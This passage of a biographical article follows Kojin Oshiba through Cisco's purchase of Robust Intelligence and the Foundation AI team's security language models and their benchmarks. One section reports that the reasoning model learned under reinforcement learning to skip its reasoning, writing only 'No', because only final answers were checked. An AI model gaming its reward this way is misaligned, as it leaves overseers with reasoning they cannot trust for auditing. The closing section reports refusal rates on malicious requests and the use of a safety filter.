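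In June 2026 the association set up a study group with Japan's Trust & Safety Association on deepfakes, rights infringement and other problems with AI-generated content, and planned a report for August, according to Washinmura's *AI Governance Association and Trust & Safety Association Jointly Establish* (2026). That month it also formed a partnership with GARP, an international association for risk managers, to promote responsible AI governance in Japan, according to Jp¥online's *Japan's AI Governance Association Partners With GARP to Align AI Oversight* (2026). Both accounts are based on press releases, and neither indicates what Oshiba contributed.

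### The sale to Cisco

On 26 August 2024, Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Cisco already owned part of the company, having invested about two years earlier. It had completed the purchase by 24 September, according to an update to its announcement (Cisco, 2024).

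The only figure for the price comes from Warner, who writes that Singer accepted Cisco's $400 million bid after receiving three other offers. Her publisher, Sequoia, had invested in Robust Intelligence, so it had reason to know the price and to present the sale as a success.

Cisco's accounts do not give a separate price for Robust Intelligence, but they do set an upper limit on part of it. Cisco recorded a total purchase price of $225 million for the acquisitions it completed in the quarter that ended on 26 October 2024. There were two, Robust Intelligence and the software security company DeepFactor, as Cisco's finance chief confirmed in Lightwave's *Cisco is ready to take on the AI transformation*. Robust Intelligence could therefore account for no more than $225 million of the recorded price. A later correction did not close the gap either, since Cisco (2025) reported only $293 million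 for all its acquisitions in the full financial year.

Both figures could be right. Cisco often offers people at an acquired company extra money to stay, which it records as pay rather than as part of the purchase price. If the whole $400 million came from the recorded price and such payments, the payments must have been worth at least $175 million. Cisco recorded $297 million of acquisition-related pay in that quarter, but this also covered earlier purchases, including the much larger software company Splunk, so the total doesn't show how much was for people at Robust Intelligence. The value of Cisco's existing stake might also explain some of the difference.

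The $400 million figure is plausible for the whole deal, but it probably overstates what Cisco paid for the company itself. Investors had valued Robust Intelligence at more than $200 million in 2021. A $400 million sale would be roughly twice that, but if shareholders received no more than $225 million, they got little more than the 2021 valuation.

Cisco wanted to build the technology into its security and networking products. A separate firewall protects only the applications connected to it. A network supplier can also inspect AI traffic passing through equipment that customers already have, which could cover applications their security staff had overlooked. Cisco also had financial reasons for the purchase, as its networking revenue that quarter was 23% lower than a year earlier. SiliconANGLE described the purchase as part of Cisco's move from network hardware towards security and more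 regular income.

Singer told Warner that he sold the company because language models were growing faster than it could, and he needed a larger partner to have the effect he wanted. "Cisco runs the internet", he said, and he hoped that every AI application running through it could have the firewall's protection. Money may also have mattered, although Warner does not discuss it. The company had not announced a funding round since December 2021, and competing with much larger suppliers would have been expensive.

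## At Cisco since the sale: work, public roles and recognition

### Oshiba's position

Oshiba moved to Cisco in September 2024. Gold House, an American group that promotes Asian Pacific leaders, and the Silicon Valley Japan Platform (SVJP), a network that links business people in Silicon Valley and Japan, both write in their biographies of him that he "now leads [Cisco's] AI organization". Cisco's own pages about its AI security work do not support so broad a description.

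The only specific title for Oshiba comes from The Org, a website of company organisation charts, which lists him as Director of Engineering, AI, since September 2024. The Org is not a Cisco source, and its entry does not place him in any team. Singer has been the public head of the work. When Cisco launched Foundation AI, a team that builds AI models for cybersecurity, Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025) named Singer as its leader and gave his title as vice-president of AI and security. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him under the same title the following January. Cisco's page about the team names no leader and does not mention Oshiba.

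The phrase in the biographies therefore most likely means that Oshiba manages engineers in Foundation AI, under Singer, though it could refer to something wider. Cisco's author page for Huaibo Zhao, a Foundation AI researcher, also places him in a group called "AI Software & Platform". The team may therefore belong to a larger AI unit, but there is no sign that Oshiba runs that unit.

Three technical reports on the team's models are better evidence of where he worked, since they all list him as an author at Foundation AI. His name comes near the end each time, where research groups often put their managers. That would fit a director of engineering, but none of the reports states what he contributed.

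The last of the three, from January 2026, is the latest dated source that places him at Cisco. It uses an asterisk to mark some authors who did the work "while at Foundation AI", and Oshiba has no asterisk. Gold House's page still listed him as leading Cisco's AI organisation in mid-2026, when it advertised a deadline of 28 August, but biographies often stay online long after they go out of date. It is unclear whether he was still at Cisco at the end of 2026.

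### What became of the firewall

Robust Intelligence's technology went into Cisco AI Defense, a product for protecting companies' AI applications that Cisco launched early in 2025. *Security for AI / AI Agent Defense Claw*, a presentation from Cisco's Japanese business (三澤, 2026), links the purchase of Robust Intelligence directly to AI Defense. It dates the purchase to June 2024, two months before Cisco announced it. According to 三澤, Cisco has bought companies to cover every step from finding the AI that a customer uses to testing it, protecting it and monitoring it in operation. The testing and protection steps correspond to Robust Intelligence's tests and firewall. Cisco has not said how much of the original code remains in the product.

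Schwartz (2025), in *Cisco AI Defense*, lists the risks the product addresses, including leaks of private data, attacks, regulatory breaches and weaknesses in third-party components. To show the need for it, he cites a Cisco survey in which 86% of organisations reported an AI-related security incident in the previous year and only 45% had the resources and expertise to fully assess their AI's security. Cisco ran the survey and sells the product, so these figures are weak evidence of how common serious incidents are.

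### Foundation AI

AI Defense continued the work of securing AI, while Foundation AI, which Cisco (2025) announced on 28 April 2025, mainly uses AI for security. For example, an AI firewall might stop an attacker from manipulating a bank's chatbot, whereas a security model might help the bank's staff decide which of the day's thousands of security alerts need attention.

In its launch post, *Foundation AI*, Cisco argued that language models had changed cybersecurity much less than other industries because general models lack specialist knowledge, real incidents are too rare and secret to provide much training data, and the older systems many companies run are hard to connect to AI. Cisco decided to release most of the team's work openly. Many security departments cannot send their data to an outside AI service, and a supplier can withdraw a model they depend on. A department that downloads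 a model can run it on its own machines and train it further.

The Foundation AI team came mostly from Robust Intelligence. Mick Baccio, a security adviser who joined the team from Splunk, told IT Brew's *Public to private* (2025) that Cisco had "paired up" a cybersecurity research team with the start-up. Foundation AI also kept some of the start-up's original purpose. Companies often download AI models from public collections, and a model file can contain malware. The team built checks for malware, restrictive licences and banned suppliers, and Cisco added them to its existing security products.

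Cisco's launch post that day said that only a base model was available and that the reasoning model would follow in the summer. Its press release said the team had already published the first open-source reasoning model for security, but the reasoning model did not come out until January 2026.

### Training a general model on security text

Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* how they made the base model, Foundation-Sec-8B, from Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The "8B" refers to its 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta had trained Llama to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge quantity of general text. The team continued that training on security text, so the model kept most of what it had learned and picked up the field's facts and vocabulary.

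Most of the effort went into finding the text. Ready-made collections of web pages were unsuitable because their filters look for ordinary English, and a description of a software flaw is so full of code and abbreviations that it can fail the test. The team therefore ran its own crawler, which followed links outwards from security websites and gathered more than 4 terabytes of data. A first filter kept any page containing one of about 800 security terms, but it let through too much. The team then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that Google's Gemini had labelled as relevant or irrelevant. After cleaning and removing duplicates, they had about 0.6% of the original data, or 5.1 billion tokens. (The January 2026 report gives 8 billion for the same model and does not explain the difference.)

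A base model only continues text, so it is awkward to use as an assistant. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, August 2025) presented a version that follows instructions. The team trained it on examples of requests with good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. They avoided teaching it new facts about security at this stage because earlier research had found that doing so makes a model more likely to invent things.

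The third version writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) started again from the base model and trained it on about two million worked examples, generated with help from another Gemini model. They then used reinforcement learning. The model answered each question five times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the correct ones more likely.

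The program checked only the final answer, and the training method favoured short outputs, so the model learned to skip the reasoning. In some runs it wrote only "No" where its reasoning should have been, then gave the right answer. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The penalty makes the model write something substantial, but it does not check whether the reasoning is sound or whether the answer depends on it. That matters because Yang and colleagues present the visible reasoning as something a security analyst can audit.

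### How good the models are

All three reports include a task of matching a specific software flaw to the general weakness behind it. For example, if a shop's website passes whatever a visitor types into the search box to the database as part of a command, the right answer is SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes an instruction to the database. A tempting wrong answer is cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. Short descriptions of the two can look alike, but programmers fix them differently.

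The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The test conditions changed from one report to the next, so only scores in the same row can be properly compared.

| Version and date | Foundation AI | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion parameters | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, April 2025 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Instruction-following, August 2025 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 65.5 (GPT-4o-mini) |
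| Reasoning, January 2026 | 75.3 | 53.1 | 68.4 | 72.8 (GPT-5) |

The gain over the 8-billion-parameter Llama is large every time, so the extra training clearly worked for this task. The comparisons with bigger models are less conclusive. In April 2025 the lead over the larger Llama was 1.1 points, less than the model's own variation between runs. GPT-4o-mini was also tested without the five worked examples that the base models received. Google's SecGemini, a closed model for security, had scored 86.1%, according to Google.

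The specialist model also looks better on this task than on broader tests. On one test of security knowledge, the base model did no better than the Llama model it was built from, and on another it did slightly worse. It scored 59.3% on a test of general knowledge, down from Llama's 61.7%. In January 2026 GPT-5 beat the reasoning model on eight of ten security tests. The widest gap was on questions that require several steps of reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 64.3% and the reasoning model scored 41.1%.

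Yang and colleagues also repeated the matching task with newer flaws, mostly from 2025, to test the models on material that was not in their training data. The specialist model's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 2.5 points to 0.3, effectively a tie. Nearly every model did worse on the newer flaws, so those flaws may just be harder to match. But GPT-5's score fell less than the specialist's, and some of the specialist's earlier lead may have come from training on older entries in the public databases.

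Even a tie with GPT-5 is impressive for a model this small, but it falls well short of Cisco's launch claim that the reasoning model could beat general models "three orders of magnitude larger". A model a thousand times the size of Cisco's 8-billion-parameter model would have 8 trillion parameters, and the largest rival of known size in the January report has about 120 billion.

GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and none of the reports compares Foundation AI's models with anything newer. General models improved greatly over the following year, especially at reasoning and at finding and fixing software flaws. The leading general models of late 2026 are almost certainly far better than an 8-billion-parameter specialist model at most security work, and they may have overtaken it on the matching task too.

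The arguments for the small model are now mostly practical. It can run on a single Nvidia A100 chip, as Techzine reported, so a company can use it cheaply and keep its data in-house. For a narrow, repetitive job, these advantages can matter more than general ability. Techzine's *Cisco Foundation AI takes on key role within Identity Intelligence* adds that a company can tune such a model to give nearly the same output every time.

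Cisco used a later version of the instruction-following model in Identity Intelligence, a product that monitors user accounts. In a post gathered with Cisco's *Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning*, the company called this its first customer-facing feature to run entirely on a Cisco-built model, though Meta built the underlying Llama model. Cisco also reports that the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank put the same version into its security operations centre, and that Deloitte Japan began testing it for production use. In July 2026 the team presented Antares, a family of even smaller models, with between 350 million and 3 billion parameters, that search code to locate a flaw. No public source links Oshiba to Antares or to the Japanese customers.

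### Public roles, honours and statements

Oshiba sits on the executive committee of the Silicon Valley Japan Platform (SVJP). The announcement, *SVJP Welcomes Kojin Oshiba as new Executive Committee Member*, is undated but mentions the sale to Cisco, so he joined in late 2024 or after. Gold House publishes his biography without explaining his connection to the organisation, so the biography is not evidence of a particular post or award.

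According to both biographies, he was also named to the Forbes 30 Under 30 lists for North America and Japan, but neither gives a year. The Iroha's *Business*, an index of profiles of Japanese professionals, mentions one Forbes listing, in enterprise technology. This lends some support to the North American claim, but it is not independent confirmation from Forbes. The biographies are the only sources for the Japanese listing.

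The profile in The Iroha, "Creating the First AI Firewall", appeared on 5 September 2024, ten days after Cisco announced the purchase. Oshiba appears to have given no interviews and published no articles under his own name in 2025 or 2026. Singer has explained Foundation AI to the press and on Cisco's blog. In 2023 Oshiba told Weekly BCN that perfecting a technology was not enough and that someone also had to put it to use in society, but there is no comparable statement from his time at Cisco.

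The closest thing to a statement of Oshiba's own views is the argument in the reports he co-authored, though it is the position of a team of about twenty and may not match his in every detail. Kassianik and colleagues list the safety restrictions on commercial models among the obstacles for defenders. A model that refuses to discuss attacks is not much use to someone whose job is to stop them. They add that serious attackers have the money and data to train their own models, so an open security model helps reduce that advantage.

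Less capable attackers can download an open model too. Weerawardhena and colleagues acknowledge that their version had no dedicated safety training or specific training to resist prompt injection. It refused or safely handled 92% of 400 malicious requests, and 99% when they added Llama Guard, a filter from Meta. They strongly recommend such a filter, which does part of the job of the AI firewall Oshiba used to sell. A company can use one to protect its own staff and customers, but an attacker who downloads the model can leave the filter off.
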